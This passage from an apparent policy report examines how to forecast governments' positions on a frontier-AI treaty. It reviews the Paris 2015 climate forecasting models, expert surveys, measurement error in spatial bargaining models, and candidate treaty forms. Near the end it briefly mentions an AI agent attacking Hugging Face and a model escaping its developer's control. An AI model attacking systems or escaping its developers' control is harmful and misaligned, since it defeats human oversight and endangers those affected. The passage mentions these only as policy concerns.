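The clusters are equally poor at predicting states' positions on a treaty. Finland is in the group whose strategies cover the eight themes least, but its president helped launch the call for control of frontier AI. The United Arab Emirates, in the same group, was among the first to endorse it. Singapore shares a cluster with China and Japan, but has gone further than either in suggesting a specific kind of UN treaty. This is not surprising, because none of the eight themes covers international obligations.

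Theme scores also may not show which side a government takes. The American strategy belongs to a cluster with "climate" in its name, although Trump has dismissed warnings about climate change. The label describes the whole cluster, so the American score on climate may be low. But even a high score could mean a document discusses climate policy in order to reject it.

The position of the United States depends on which document represents it. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan, a broad strategy that puts the country in the growth-oriented cluster. They note that the administration's shorter, narrower legislative recommendations from March 2026 would put it elsewhere on the map. This difference does not necessarily mean the government changed its mind, since it wrote the two documents for different purposes.

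The explanations American delegates gave for their UN votes, and Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, deal directly with international rules, so they would be more natural choices for a treaty forecast than either domestic document. A researcher could score the two sets separately and repeat the forecast with each. If the forecast changed, the result would depend on the choice of text, and the researcher could report a range for the American position instead of a single point.

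## How well did such models forecast the Paris climate agreement?

Forecasters rarely get to test a bargaining model on a global agreement, and the best test so far is the Paris climate conference of December 2015. In October and November 2015, researchers published forecasts for 13 disputed issues, using an expert survey and two computer simulations. The team included developers of both simulations, who worked from a common list of issues and largely the same data. *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2016) then compared the forecasts with the text governments adopted.

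### Actors, issues and scores

The researchers identified the issues from interviews with negotiators, countries' submissions and a draft text from February 2015. They gave each issue a scale from 0 to 100. On the legal form of emissions targets, for example, 0 meant no binding agreement, 50 meant a binding agreement requiring each country to have a non-binding target, and 100 meant binding targets for each country.

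They reduced the conference to 16 actors: seven countries, the EU and eight groups, such as the African Group and the Alliance of Small Island States. Each actor had one position per issue.

The researchers estimated actors' positions by reading 185 documents that countries and groups had submitted since 2011 and by interviewing negotiators. They judged salience and flexibility themselves, partly from how often and how strongly an actor had stated its position. Both the negotiators and the researchers scored influence, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated. *Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations* (Stokman and Thomson, 2015) lists influence scores based mainly on practitioners' estimates: 100 for China and the United States, 75 for the EU, 50 for the small island states and 5 for a group of left-wing Latin American governments.

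Some positions were missing. Brazil and China, for instance, had no clear position on emissions goals for 2050 and 2100.

### The expert survey

In September 2015, the researchers invited 104 people who followed the talks to predict the outcome on each scale, and 38 did. A third of the respondents were researchers themselves and a quarter were negotiators. Most (82%) came from Western Europe and other rich countries such as the United States, though their predictions did not differ noticeably from the others'. The researchers asked the experts for the outcome they expected rather than the one they wanted, then averaged the answers.

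### The Exchange Model

The Exchange Model, which the sociologist Frans Stokman helped develop, simulates issue linkage as a series of trades between pairs of actors. It first calculates the expected outcome on each issue without trading by averaging all positions, weighted by influence times salience.

Suppose two equally influential countries, X and Y, disagree about emissions rules and finance. X wants 0 on both issues and Y wants 100 on both. X gives emissions a salience of 80 and finance a salience of 20, while Y does the reverse. Without a trade, the expected outcome is 20 on emissions and 80 on finance. If Y moves to 0 on emissions and X moves to 100 on finance, the outcomes become 0 on emissions and 100 on finance. Each country gets 20 points closer to what it wants on its main issue and 20 points further away on the other. Weighted by salience, each gains 80 × 20 − 20 × 20 = 1,200.

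The computer searches all pairs of actors and issues for such trades and makes the most valuable ones first. It sizes each trade so that both partners gain equally. In the next round, actors start somewhere between their old and new positions, staying closer to the old one on issues they care about most. After ten rounds, positions have usually stopped moving.

In the forecast published before Paris, Stokman and Thomson's simulation produced 129 possible trades in the first round. In one, the United States gave way to China on advance reviews of national targets, and in return China gave way on the amount of climate finance.

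Trades can also hurt countries that take no part in them. The model adds up these side effects, and a powerful actor with large losses may oppose the final deal. Stokman and Thomson warned of this risk for Brazil and China.

The team ran two versions of the model. The inclusive version allowed trades between any two issues, while the restrictive version allowed them only within groups of related issues, such as finance.

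### The Predictioneer's Game

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita designed the Predictioneer's Game for negotiations in which actors can threaten or punish one another. The game treats each issue separately, so actors cannot trade a concession on finance for one on emissions.

In each round, every actor plays a short game with every other actor twice, once moving first and once moving second. With 16 actors, there are 240 games. The first mover decides whether to propose that the other change its position. The other accepts or makes a counter-proposal. The first mover can then offer a compromise or try to coerce the other at some loss to itself. If it offers a compromise, the other can agree or use coercion itself. The target of any coercion either retaliates or gives in.

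Each actor doesn't know whether another is a hawk, which prefers coercion to compromise, or a dove, which prefers compromise to coercion. It also doesn't know whether the other would retaliate. It starts by treating each possibility as equally likely and revises its beliefs using Bayes' rule. For example, if hawks would make a tough counter-proposal 80% of the time and doves 40% of the time, seeing one would raise the estimated chance that the other actor is a hawk from 50% to 67%.

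Positions, influence and salience can change between rounds. The simulation stops when the average actor expects to be worse off in the next round, or when an actor with a veto prefers to stop. The forecast is an average of the proposals that actors could credibly make, weighted by influence and salience, and smoothed over neighbouring rounds.

### Deciding what Paris had decided

The forecasts were difficult to score. The researchers asked 12 independent experts to place the final text on the same scales, and six replied. On eight of the 13 issues, the six experts' answers spanned more than 20 points. A member of one large negotiating team said that delegates spent much of the next conference, in May 2016, working out what governments had decided in Paris.

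The researchers therefore coded the text themselves, citing the relevant articles for each score. Their two attempts gave nearly identical results. But they had also made the forecasts, and some were testing their own models. Forecast errors of a few points mean little when independent experts disagree this much about the outcome.

### The errors

The table shows each method's average distance from the coded outcome across the 13 issues. The last row is a benchmark, calculated from the same outcomes, for a forecaster who answered 50 every time.

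| Method | Average error in points | Issues within 10 points | Issues missed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' predictions | 14.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Individual experts, on average | 20.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange Model, inclusive | 24.4 | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange Model, restrictive | 18.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Always answering 50 | 18.8 | 4 | 1 |

Neither simulation clearly beat the benchmark. If the goals for 2050 and 2100 are excluded because their data were incomplete, answering 50 every time would have produced an average error of 15.9, compared with 17.1 for the restrictive Exchange Model, 18.0 for the Predictioneer's Game and 11.6 for the experts' average.

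The simulations did best on the goal for 2100. The agreement aims to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, which the researchers coded as 80. The three simulations gave between 85 and 91, while the experts averaged 33. The simulations did much worse on the 2050 goal, where the outcome was 10, close to no goal. The inclusive Exchange Model had forecast 69, or a cut in emissions of about 70%.

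The simulations also forecast the amount of climate finance poorly. Governments agreed to an unspecified increase above $100 billion a year, coded as 20. The experts' average forecast was 17, while the simulations gave between 41 and 60. Stokman and Thomson's original forecast was 77, or about $375 billion, but it fell to 60 after the team revised its inputs, including the influence scores. A weighted average counts the wishes of countries that would receive the money, even though the countries that would pay can refuse. The experts may have allowed for that possibility of refusal.

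### Which differences are significant?

Sprinz and colleagues report that the experts' combined prediction was significantly better than individual predictions, because it had the smaller error on all 13 issues. But the error of an average can never be larger than the average of the individual errors. If the outcome is 50 and two experts predict 30 and 60, their errors average 15, while their combined prediction of 45 is off by 5. If both predict too high, the average error and the combined prediction's error are equal. The combined prediction therefore could not have had the larger error on any issue, so the significance test adds no information. The size of the improvement, from 20.8 points to 14.9, is useful because it shows that many of the experts' errors cancelled out.

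Across the 13 issues, the restrictive Exchange Model was more accurate than the Predictioneer's Game on six, less accurate on six, and tied on one. None of the differences between the simulations was statistically significant, nor was the experts' lead over them. With so few issues, a method would have to be more accurate on at least 11 to reach the usual significance threshold, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

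The restrictive Exchange Model did better than the inclusive one on nine issues and worse on two. This is weak evidence that countries trade mainly within groups of related issues. Sprinz and colleagues suggest that countries do this because officials from different ministries negotiate different topics.

That result is hard to reconcile with the original forecast of whether the talks would succeed. Stokman and Thomson were cautiously optimistic if negotiators kept all the issues linked, though they still expected three serious obstacles. If negotiators handled related issues separately, they expected nine obstacles and a much harder path to agreement. Finance seems to have been negotiated largely separately, yet governments still reached an agreement. The model may not have accounted for how much leaders wanted to avoid another failure. Håkon Sælen, one of the researchers, told Pashley,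 in *‘Predictioneers’ forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory*, that the models could not capture shifts in the mood of the room.

### Copenhagen and the claim of 90% accuracy

Both modellers had also forecast the outcome of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, which failed to produce a binding agreement. Bueno de Mesquita expected "a feel-good agreement" with "no teeth", according to ABC7 News' *Hoover scholar predicts U.N. climate conference failure*.

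Stokman (2009), in *Kopenhagen klimaatverdrag niet meer haalbaar?*, used interviews with two experts to model seven issues. He forecast that two of them would block an overall agreement: whether to extend the Kyoto Protocol, and what to require of China, India and other fast-growing economies. He thought governments could still reach a deal that would extend Kyoto but make American, Chinese and Indian contributions voluntary.

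Pashley writes that events proved both men right. Their forecasts of failure were correct, but failure was not hard to predict by then. In his own report, dated nine days before the conference opened, Stokman treated it as already clear that governments would not sign a treaty there.

Bueno de Mesquita's models have a much larger record outside climate talks. Sprinz and colleagues put the models' accuracy at over 90%, based on hundreds of published applications. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) is more cautious about his older model. It reports that evaluators found the model right about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases, but notes that most of them did not explain how they measured accuracy. In an evaluation for the CIA, the experts who supplied the data also pointed in the right direction about 90% of the time, but the model was exactly right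 about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts.

Tests on EU decisions are easier to interpret because researchers compared several methods on the same cases. The political scientist Christopher Achen found that the average of governments' initial positions, weighted by influence and salience, did about as well as any of the more complex models. Bueno de Mesquita replies that EU decisions are unusually cooperative and that his models are meant for harder bargaining. On nine EU issues with complete data, his new model had an average error of 8.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the weighted average. In Paris, where there was more at stake and less agreement about the rules, the new model's error was more than twice as large.

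Outsiders have also found the older model hard to check. Scholz, Calbert and Smith tried to rebuild it at Australia's defence research organisation, as they describe in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*. They found no clear account of it in the open literature, and significant errors in the published descriptions. Bueno de Mesquita had not published the code, which he said belonged to his former firm. The three researchers pieced together several papers and reproduced his published results fairly closely. Their work does not cover the Predictioneer's Game, versions of which he has made available online.

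The economist Robin Hanson, in *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (Cato Unbound, 2011), praises Bueno de Mesquita for publishing specific predictions. But he argues that a record in academic journals is no substitute for an open competition in which many kinds of forecasters answer the same questions. The Paris study partly did this by including an expert survey, which had the lowest average error.

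### What AI forecasters would have to work with

The Paris forecasters could draw on more than two decades of climate diplomacy. Talks on frontier AI offer much less.

| Before the Paris conference | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Negotiations under a treaty adopted in 1992 | Summits since 2023, but no treaty negotiations on frontier models |
| A draft text nine months before the conference | No draft; Singapore has suggested exploring a convention |
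| 13 issues that negotiators recognised | Recurring topics, such as testing and incident reporting, but no agreed agenda |
| Formal negotiating groups | Existing groups such as the EU and G77, and growing lists of signatories |
| 185 documents setting out positions | Speeches, votes and national rules, few of them about treaty duties |
| A joint American and Chinese commitment to reach an agreement | An American and Chinese channel for incidents, while the United States rejects global rules |
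| A fixed date for a decision | A request from the UN Secretary-General for a framework within a year |

The missing positions are a particular problem. China had no clear view on two of the 13 climate issues, and the simulations were badly wrong on one of them. China has no stated position on three of the five AI questions compared earlier. A modeller could guess these positions, but the forecast would then depend heavily on guesses about one of the two most important countries.

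The expert survey would be the easiest method to reuse. It needs no influence scores or theory of bargaining, and researchers could repeat it after each major summit. The experts' average error on Paris would be about 1.5 points on the 0–10 depth scale used earlier. That would usually be small enough to distinguish a treaty on incident reporting, at 2, from one that requires testing, at 5. But the experts missed by the equivalent of more than 2 points on four of the 13 issues, and AI experts would have no draft text to guide them.

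The simulations could still help to explore which trades might make a deal possible, as long as users do not treat the results as precise forecasts. The failed forecast on climate finance suggests that users should also check whether the countries bearing the cost would accept the predicted outcome.

The Paris study covered only what governments would agree to in December 2015, not whether they would keep to it. The United States joined the agreement and has since withdrawn from it twice.

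## Where do these methods fail for frontier AI?

Talks on frontier AI have no agreed agenda, so researchers have to decide what a scale measures before they can place governments on it. Governments may also change their positions, hide them or not have any yet. Small errors in placing them can produce large errors in a forecast.

### Why left and right work for parties

Political scientists can place most European parties on a line from left to right because people have used those words in politics for more than two centuries. *The struggle over dimensionality* (De Vries and Marks, 2012) traces them to 1789, when supporters of the old French order sat to the right of the assembly's president and supporters of the revolution sat to his left. The left now generally stands for a more redistributive state and the right for a more market-oriented one, so experts in different countries read a left-right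 question in much the same way.

People's positions on economic issues also tend to be correlated. Rovny and Marks (2016) point out in *Issues and Dimensions in Public Opinion* that someone's view of privatisation predicts their views on welfare spending and progressive taxation fairly well. A researcher who knows a few of a party's economic positions can therefore guess the rest.

Views on crime, abortion and immigration are less closely related to one another, and how they relate to economic views depends on a country's history. In Western Europe, people on the economic left tend to be socially liberal. In all ten Central and Eastern European countries that Rovny and Marks examined, people on the economic left were less tolerant of same-sex marriage and more opposed to immigration.

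Even for voters, the number of dimensions depends on what researchers ask. Rovny and Marks applied the same statistical method to three large surveys in the same twelve countries. They found three to five dimensions in one survey, six or seven in another, and eight to ten in the third. They suspect the difference comes from how many questions each survey asked and how specific they were, because ideology shapes people's views on state intervention in general more than their views on, say, arts funding. Researchers cannot avoid the problem by sampling issues at random, as they would with voters, because they can divide any issue into smaller ones without end.

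### AI has no settled line yet

Incident reporting involves more than one issue, since a government could score 8 on how quickly it would report an incident and 1 on how widely it would share the report.

Within countries, opinion on AI may already be splitting along left-right lines. Chueri and Törnberg identified an axis in debates about AI and work on which the radical right sits beside the mainstream right, even though earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical right parties. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Republican local officials supported AI regulation significantly less than others did, and Democrats significantly more.

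A government's left-right position is a poor guide to its views on a treaty when it hasn't stated them. Speeches on AI and work made up less than 1% of parliamentary debate even in 2026, and states' positions don't follow the left-right pattern. Germany's centre-right chancellor and Australia's Labor government both endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish call, and Russia has opposed UN texts on military AI while promoting a UN role in civilian AI.

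De Vries and Marks describe two ways to choose dimensions. Researchers can set them in advance from theory or derive them statistically from positions on many issues. For AI, the statistical approach would mostly reflect which few resolutions happened to reach a vote. Benoit and Laver (2012) note in *The dimensionality of political space* that the issues researchers use to describe political competition affect how they understand the space in which parties compete. They compare such descriptions to the London Underground map, which people should judge by its purpose. For a treaty forecast, the most useful dimensions are probably ones that could become clauses, such as whether inspectors may enter a computing site.

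### A map of control and private power

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) contains a map that is useful for one purpose but can mislead when used for another. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, published the paper in May to advise the EU on strategy. The map's vertical axis shows how much direct control a state has over AI. The horizontal axis shows how concentrated private power is, from many firms on the left to a few on the right.

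China is in the upper left, with strong state control. It has large AI firms, but CERRE counts private power there as dispersed because the firms must serve the state's aims. In CERRE's view, US federal policy has been moving towards the same corner since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The AI Act puts the EU in the upper right, although European competition law pulls it leftwards. Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore are lower down on the right because they have limited control over powerful foreign firms.

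CERRE deliberately combines a state's willingness to control AI with its ability to do so, reasoning that firms are equally free whether the state lacks the will or the ability. That makes sense for describing who controls AI now, but a treaty forecast has to treat the two separately.

If a researcher scores willingness and ability from 0 to 10 and takes the lower score as the amount of control, a state with a willingness of 8 and an ability of 3 gets the same score, 3, as a state with a willingness of 3 and an ability of 8. The first state may want a treaty because it cannot control foreign developers alone, while the second may see no need for one. Canada looks more like the first, since it hosts no frontier developer, has little power over those abroad and has endorsed both of the autumn's main calls.

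The map also places the United States near China, but they would be far apart on a scale of support for a governing role for the UN, which the United States rejects and China supports. CERRE recognises this difference and discusses each state's preference for global harmonisation separately. It also leaves the UN's forums off the map because they have not yet produced a legal instrument.

A forecaster could still use CERRE's analysis by scoring each state separately on willingness, ability and support for common rules. The willingness and support scores would help estimate which treaty a state might accept, and the ability score would help estimate whether it could carry one out.

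### When "safety" means different things

Governments that support AI safety may mean different things by it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that this is true of the EU, the United States and China. They measured which terms appeared near each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

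They moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases through the texts and counted how often two terms fell within it together. They then compared this count with what chance would predict, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log₂[P(*x*,*y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂P(*x*,*y*)

Here P(*x*) and P(*y*) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and P(*x*,*y*) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. In the EU texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows, "health" in 975 and both in 715, for a score of 0.52. The published scores imply about 7,400 windows in total, so only about 213 would contain both terms by chance.

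Guo and Zhang also drew a network for each jurisdiction, linking terms that appeared together more often than chance would predict. One measure counts how many other terms a term is linked to. Another, eigenvector centrality, gives a high score to terms linked to well-connected terms.

| Texts | Terms closest to "safety" | Term with the most links | Terms with the highest eigenvector centrality |
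|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | High risk | Conformity assessment, notified body |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Risk | Education, employment, finance |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Generated content, labelling |

They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that must support social stability. They call this structural incommensurability, meaning that the three use the same words for different objects and have no common measure for comparing them. They therefore think technical adjustments alone cannot align the three regulatory systems.

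The figures are too weak to support such a strong conclusion, especially for the United States. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows of the American texts. A single mention of a word falls into 15 successive windows, so each word apparently occurs just once. "Safety" occurs 26 times, compared with 154 in the EU texts. If one American document had left out one sentence, the two strongest associations might have disappeared.

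"Product" is more closely tied to "safety" in the American texts (0.19, one of the better-supported American figures) than in the European ones (0.12). This is surprising if the EU is the one that treats AI as a product.

The types of document differ too. The AI Act sets out a certification procedure, so terms such as "notified body" are bound to be prominent. An American executive order or a Chinese diplomatic initiative has less reason to mention such bodies, whatever the government thinks about safety. Guo and Zhang name only a few of their documents and do not say how many they used, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from document type. A fairer test would compare documents of the same type, such as laws with other laws.

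The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text can combine the two ideas without its author intending to. Some of the American material is out of date because it describes a policy that the government abandoned when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Even perfect evidence that the three systems differ would not show that the governments cannot agree on a rule, because a treaty can define its own terms. If a treaty required developers to test whether any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could help someone make a pathogen, it would cover the same models in the EU, the United States and China. The parties might still carry it out through very different institutions. China's existing filing system, for example, would need new tests and staff.

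Guo and Zhang's study is more useful as a warning about survey questions. If experts rate the EU and China on their support for "AI safety", similar scores may reflect support for different policies. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about a specific test, harm and set of models instead of "safety".

### Positions that move within months

CERRE identifies three US federal approaches to AI in less than two years. Biden's order of October 2023 relied on stronger government oversight. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and for six months the government appeared to rely more on competition between firms. The Action Plan then presented AI as a national race with China. CERRE's account was partly out of date within weeks, because Trump's order on frontier models and the export controls on two Anthropic models both came in June 2026.

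In autumn 2026, Trump rejected global control, said he did not mind guardrails and then rejected global regulation again, all within two months. An expert who filled in a survey in early November might reasonably have placed the United States higher than one who replied three weeks later. Averaging their answers would treat the difference as disagreement between the experts, even though they were describing the US position at different times.

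The expert survey on the war in Ukraine took about half a year, and a treaty takes much longer to negotiate. Suppose a government's ideal point starts at 5 and is equally likely to move up or down by 1 each quarter. After two years, or eight quarters, the typical change is √8, or about 2.8 points. Even a perfect measurement today would then be a poor guide to what the government wants when it has to sign.

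Shorter, more frequent surveys would help, particularly if they recorded the date of each answer. They would show whether a position was changing gradually or had changed suddenly after an event, but not how it would change next. The president who negotiates a treaty may also have left office before the Senate votes on it.

### Statements that hide a position

De Vries and Marks describe a study of 132 West European parties in which Jan Rovny argues that a party can gain by blurring its position on one dimension and emphasising another. A government could likewise talk about access to AI while saying little about inspections. China has called for a "consensus-based" framework without specifying what it would contain, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government is hiding a position, divided or undecided.

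Governments that bluff to win concessions can badly distort a forecast. If a government's true ideal point is 3 but it argues for 1, the usual rule gives it a limit of 2 instead of 6, and the forecaster would wrongly rule out a treaty that required testing at depth 5. Asking more experts would not help much if they all relied on the same speeches.

*What's Wrong With EU Spatial Analysis?* (Junge and König, 2007) provides some evidence of how large such mistakes can be in EU politics. It describes a check that compared two sets of expert placements for seven EU laws. The experts had different jobs and answered at different stages of the talks. Of 31 comparable placements, 28 differed by at most 25 points on a 100-point scale, but three differed by 50 or more. Junge and König suspect that in two of those three cases the Council, which represents the member states, had argued for a position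 that only a minority of its members held.

The check suggests that experts usually agree on positions but may occasionally be very wrong about what a negotiator wants. For AI, researchers could look at how far a government moved from its opening position in past negotiations. An action that requires a government to give something up, such as giving foreign evaluators access to models, is better evidence than a speech. Some bluffs may still become clear only when another government makes a serious offer.

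### Governments without a view

Information about Chinese, Indian and Russian positions on AI has gaps, and so does data on EU laws. More than half of the 162 issues in Junge and König's data lacked either the status quo or at least one actor's position. Junge and König filled in missing positions statistically, using patterns in the rest of the data, but dropped 18 of 66 proposals because the status quo was missing.

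Filling gaps in this way works best when similar actors have known positions. No state is similar enough to China for us to infer China's position on inspections of its AI developers. If China's ideal point could be anywhere between 0 and 5, its limit could be anywhere between 0 and 10, so the forecast would not rule out any possible treaty.

A missing position may also mean that the government has not decided and will do so only after a serious incident or a first draft of a treaty. A survey should let experts answer "no settled position" and should ask them which ministry is likely to decide. The modeller can then run the forecast with several possible positions and report how much the result changes.

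### Experts who know half the question

An expert may know a lot about Kenyan foreign policy or about testing frontier models, but not both. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2015), in *Assessing the Measurement of Policy Positions in Expert Surveys*, think it unlikely that experts can assess even all European parties equally well on all issues. The problem is probably worse for AI treaties.

Surveying more experts does not necessarily solve this problem. Ecker et al. (2021), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert and party elite surveys diverge*, compared several ways of placing parties and found that disagreement among experts mattered more than their number. For some countries, a researcher might do better to pair one foreign-policy specialist with one AI specialist than to survey twenty people who each know half of the question.

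Lindstädt and colleagues also propose using bootstrapping to carry experts' uncertainty into later calculations. If six experts placed a government, the computer draws six answers at random from theirs, with repeats allowed, and averages them. It does this many times and runs the forecast with each average. The spread of the results shows how much the forecast depends on which experts took part. But if all six misread the government in the same way, the spread will be small and the forecast will look more reliable than it is.

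### Firms without a seat

A few firms decide which models to train, where to train them and who can test them, but none of them can ratify a treaty. CERRE points out that discussions in traditional forums such as the UN take place between states and do not necessarily include the firms that develop AI. Other forums, such as the OECD and the G7, involve firms but usually fewer governments.

A spatial model of treaty consent leaves firms out, even if they influence every government in it. Suppose a developer persuades its government that testing would help a foreign rival, and the government's ideal point falls from 3 to 2. The deepest treaty it would accept then falls from 6 to 4, so it would reject a testing treaty at depth 5. A forecaster who estimated the government's position before the lobbying would wrongly predict that it would accept the treaty.

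Modellers would do better to model firms' influence on their own governments, and then ask separately whether the firms would obey the resulting rules. If modellers instead included firms as actors with their own positions and influence, as the Paris simulations did with groups of countries, the model would treat a firm's opposition like a state's, even though a firm cannot refuse ratification. Modelling firms' influence on governments would require evidence on lobbying that firms and governments often keep private.

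### Small errors, large ranges

In the one-dimensional example, state A had an ideal point of 1 and would accept no treaty deeper than 2. If researchers know only that the ideal point is 1, give or take 1, that limit could be anywhere from 0 to 4. A would accept no treaty if its limit were 0, but with a limit of 4 it would accept incident reporting at depth 2 and come close to accepting mandatory testing at depth 5.

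Misjudging the status quo, *q*, also gives the wrong limit, because the limit for a state with ideal point *i* is 2*i* − *q*. If existing practice were really at 0.5 because developers already reported some incidents, A's limit would be 1.5 instead of 2.

*Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* (Slapin 2014) tested the same rule in computer simulations. Slapin gave actors known positions on a scale from 0 to 100, then added random errors with a standard deviation of 8. Forecasts based on what the less willing actor would accept were wrong by about 14 points on average. Forecasts based on a compromise between the two actors were wrong by about 9, because some of the errors cancelled out.

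Errors can also mislead researchers about which theory is correct. In Slapin's simulations, the actors always followed the rule based on consent. A statistical test favoured the right theory 77% of the time with errors of 4 points, but less than 2% of the time with errors of 8 points. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, reply that Slapin's results depend on an unrealistic assumption. They also argue that if EU decisions followed the procedural rules, models based on those rules would have made the best predictions even with large errors in the data.

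Their reply defends earlier findings about how the EU makes decisions, but calculating a treaty limit still doubles any error in the ideal point, whichever theory best fits the EU. A forecaster could use a compromise model to reduce the error, but such models can ignore a state's power to refuse, as the failed climate finance forecasts showed.

The problem grows when a forecast depends on the least willing of many states. Suppose ten states all have a true ideal point of 4, so all would accept a depth of 8. If the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 2.5. The forecast limit would then be about 4.9, even though every state would go further. Researchers can adjust poorly supported extreme scores towards those of similar states, but this might also hide a state's real reluctance.

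### Leaving out an issue

Misjudging which issues belong in the talks can distort a prediction more than misjudging who leads the talks. Junge and König ran 1,000 simulated EU negotiations and changed one assumption at a time. Changing which EU institution made the proposal moved the predicted outcome by less than 2 points out of 100 on average. Leaving out one of two issues moved it by about 6.5, and ignoring how much each actor cared about the issues moved it by about 7.

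They then repeated the exercise with data on 48 real proposals. Leaving out one of two issues changed the prediction by about 8.5 points, and reducing five issues to one changed it by about 40. Changing the institution that made the proposal changed the prediction by 3 to 8 points. Only 21% of the proposals in the wider dataset involved a single issue.

For AI, the missing issue might be chip controls. In the earlier example, adding them roughly doubled the depth of treaty A would accept. A researcher who surveyed governments only about safety would miss that deal, even if experts answered every question accurately. The best protection is to ask officials what they would want in return for accepting a duty, and to add those issues before starting the survey.

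Some choices also have only a few possible outcomes. If negotiators can choose only incident reporting at 2, testing at 5 or inspections at 8, a limit of 4.9 leads to reporting, but a limit of 5 leads to testing. Junge and König found that treating such choices as continuous changed their predictions considerably.

A government's position on one issue may depend on the outcome of another. *The merits of adding complexity*, a study of EU politics, finds that actors' preferences on spending often depended on the policy they expected, but their preferences on policy did not depend on spending. A government might likewise be willing to pay for an AI inspectorate only if its inspectors could visit foreign developers. Experts would then need to estimate the government's position on funding twice, once assuming inspectors have that power and once assuming they don't.

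### How much can better measurement fix?

Better surveys could fix much of this. With separate scales for testing, reporting and inspections, researchers would not have to assume that one number describes a government's whole position, or combine willingness with ability, as CERRE does. But each specific question needs its own evidence, because a government's general outlook is less useful for predicting its answer. Researchers are therefore likely to find more gaps in the evidence as they define the issues more precisely.

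Vignettes about imaginary governments would correct for differences in how experts use the scale. If they described specific duties, they would also help experts from different countries attach the same meaning to "safety". They would not give experts knowledge they lack. Repeated surveys would update the recorded positions, but could not predict an election or a president's change of position.

Reporting uncertainty would stop a forecaster from presenting a depth of 2 as precise when the evidence supports anything from 0 to 4. The reported range would reflect experts' disagreements and random errors better than mistakes they all share, such as taking a bluff at face value. No survey could settle a government's view for it, and firms would still influence the outcome without having a vote.

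Uncertain placements can still rule out some treaties. A's limit is between 0 and 4, so it might accept incident reporting, but it would not accept inspections at depth 8. Uncertain placements can also show that some groups of states have room to agree. If B's ideal point is 4, give or take 1, its limit is at least 6, and C's is higher. B and C would therefore both prefer a testing treaty at depth 5 to no agreement, if they were willing to go ahead without A.

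## Which binding agreements could present positions support?

Proposals for a binding agreement on frontier AI range from a ban on one harmful use to a worldwide cap on training. The table compares five of them by who has to join, which stated positions they contradict, how members could check one another's compliance, and why members would stay.

| Form | Who has to join | Positions it contradicts | Verification | Reasons to stay |
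|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban with incident reporting | States that host leading developers | Few, though the US might object to common tests | Test results and incident reports | Low cost, warnings from other members |
| UN framework convention with protocols | Many states, and the US and China before protocols can do much | US rejection of a governing role for the UN | National reports at first | A say in the protocols, technical help |
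| US-China agreement, later opened to others | The US and China | Trump's wish to protect the US lead, China's preference for the UN | Notices of training runs, checked by satellite and other intelligence | Knowledge of what the rival is doing |
| Middle-power treaty with market conditions | Enough countries to form a large market | US opposition to regulation, members' own wish for access | Tests before a model goes on sale | Combined bargaining power, shared testing |
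| Cap on training compute | The US and China, then every state that could train large models | US opposition to limits, Europe's plans to build more | Chip registers and inspectors at training sites | Fear of superintelligence, threat of sanctions or force |

### A narrow ban with incident reporting

At the Security Council meeting on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also suggested a notification system for AI incidents that affect global security. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one.

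A ban that only stopped states from using AI to develop biological weapons would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its 189 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, to develop such weapons by any means. It also obliges them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. A new treaty would be useful if it spelled out what that obligation means for AI developers. It could require developers to test whether a frontier model helps people make pathogens, and to add safeguards before releasing one that does.

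Such a treaty would contradict very little that governments have said. Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. He might still object to an international body that sets the tests. The treaty could avoid this objection by letting each government run its own tests and report the results, although other members would then have to trust those results.

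The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. It has no inspectors, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United States and Russia accuse each other of violating it and that Boris Yeltsin admitted to a Russian violation. AI models are easier to examine than secret laboratories in one respect, because an evaluator can send a model questions and read its answers. But good test questions about pathogens are themselves sensitive, and a government may not want to share them with a rival.

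Incident reports are also hard to verify, because if a developer keeps an incident quiet, nobody else may know about it. Clement Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was attacked by an AI agent in July, suggested to the Security Council that companies should have to share full agent traces, the records of what an agent did. Traces would make reports much easier to check, but they could also expose trade secrets and security flaws.

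Members would have little reason to leave, because the duties are light and a state that left would stop receiving warnings. But the treaty would do almost nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control without anyone misusing it.

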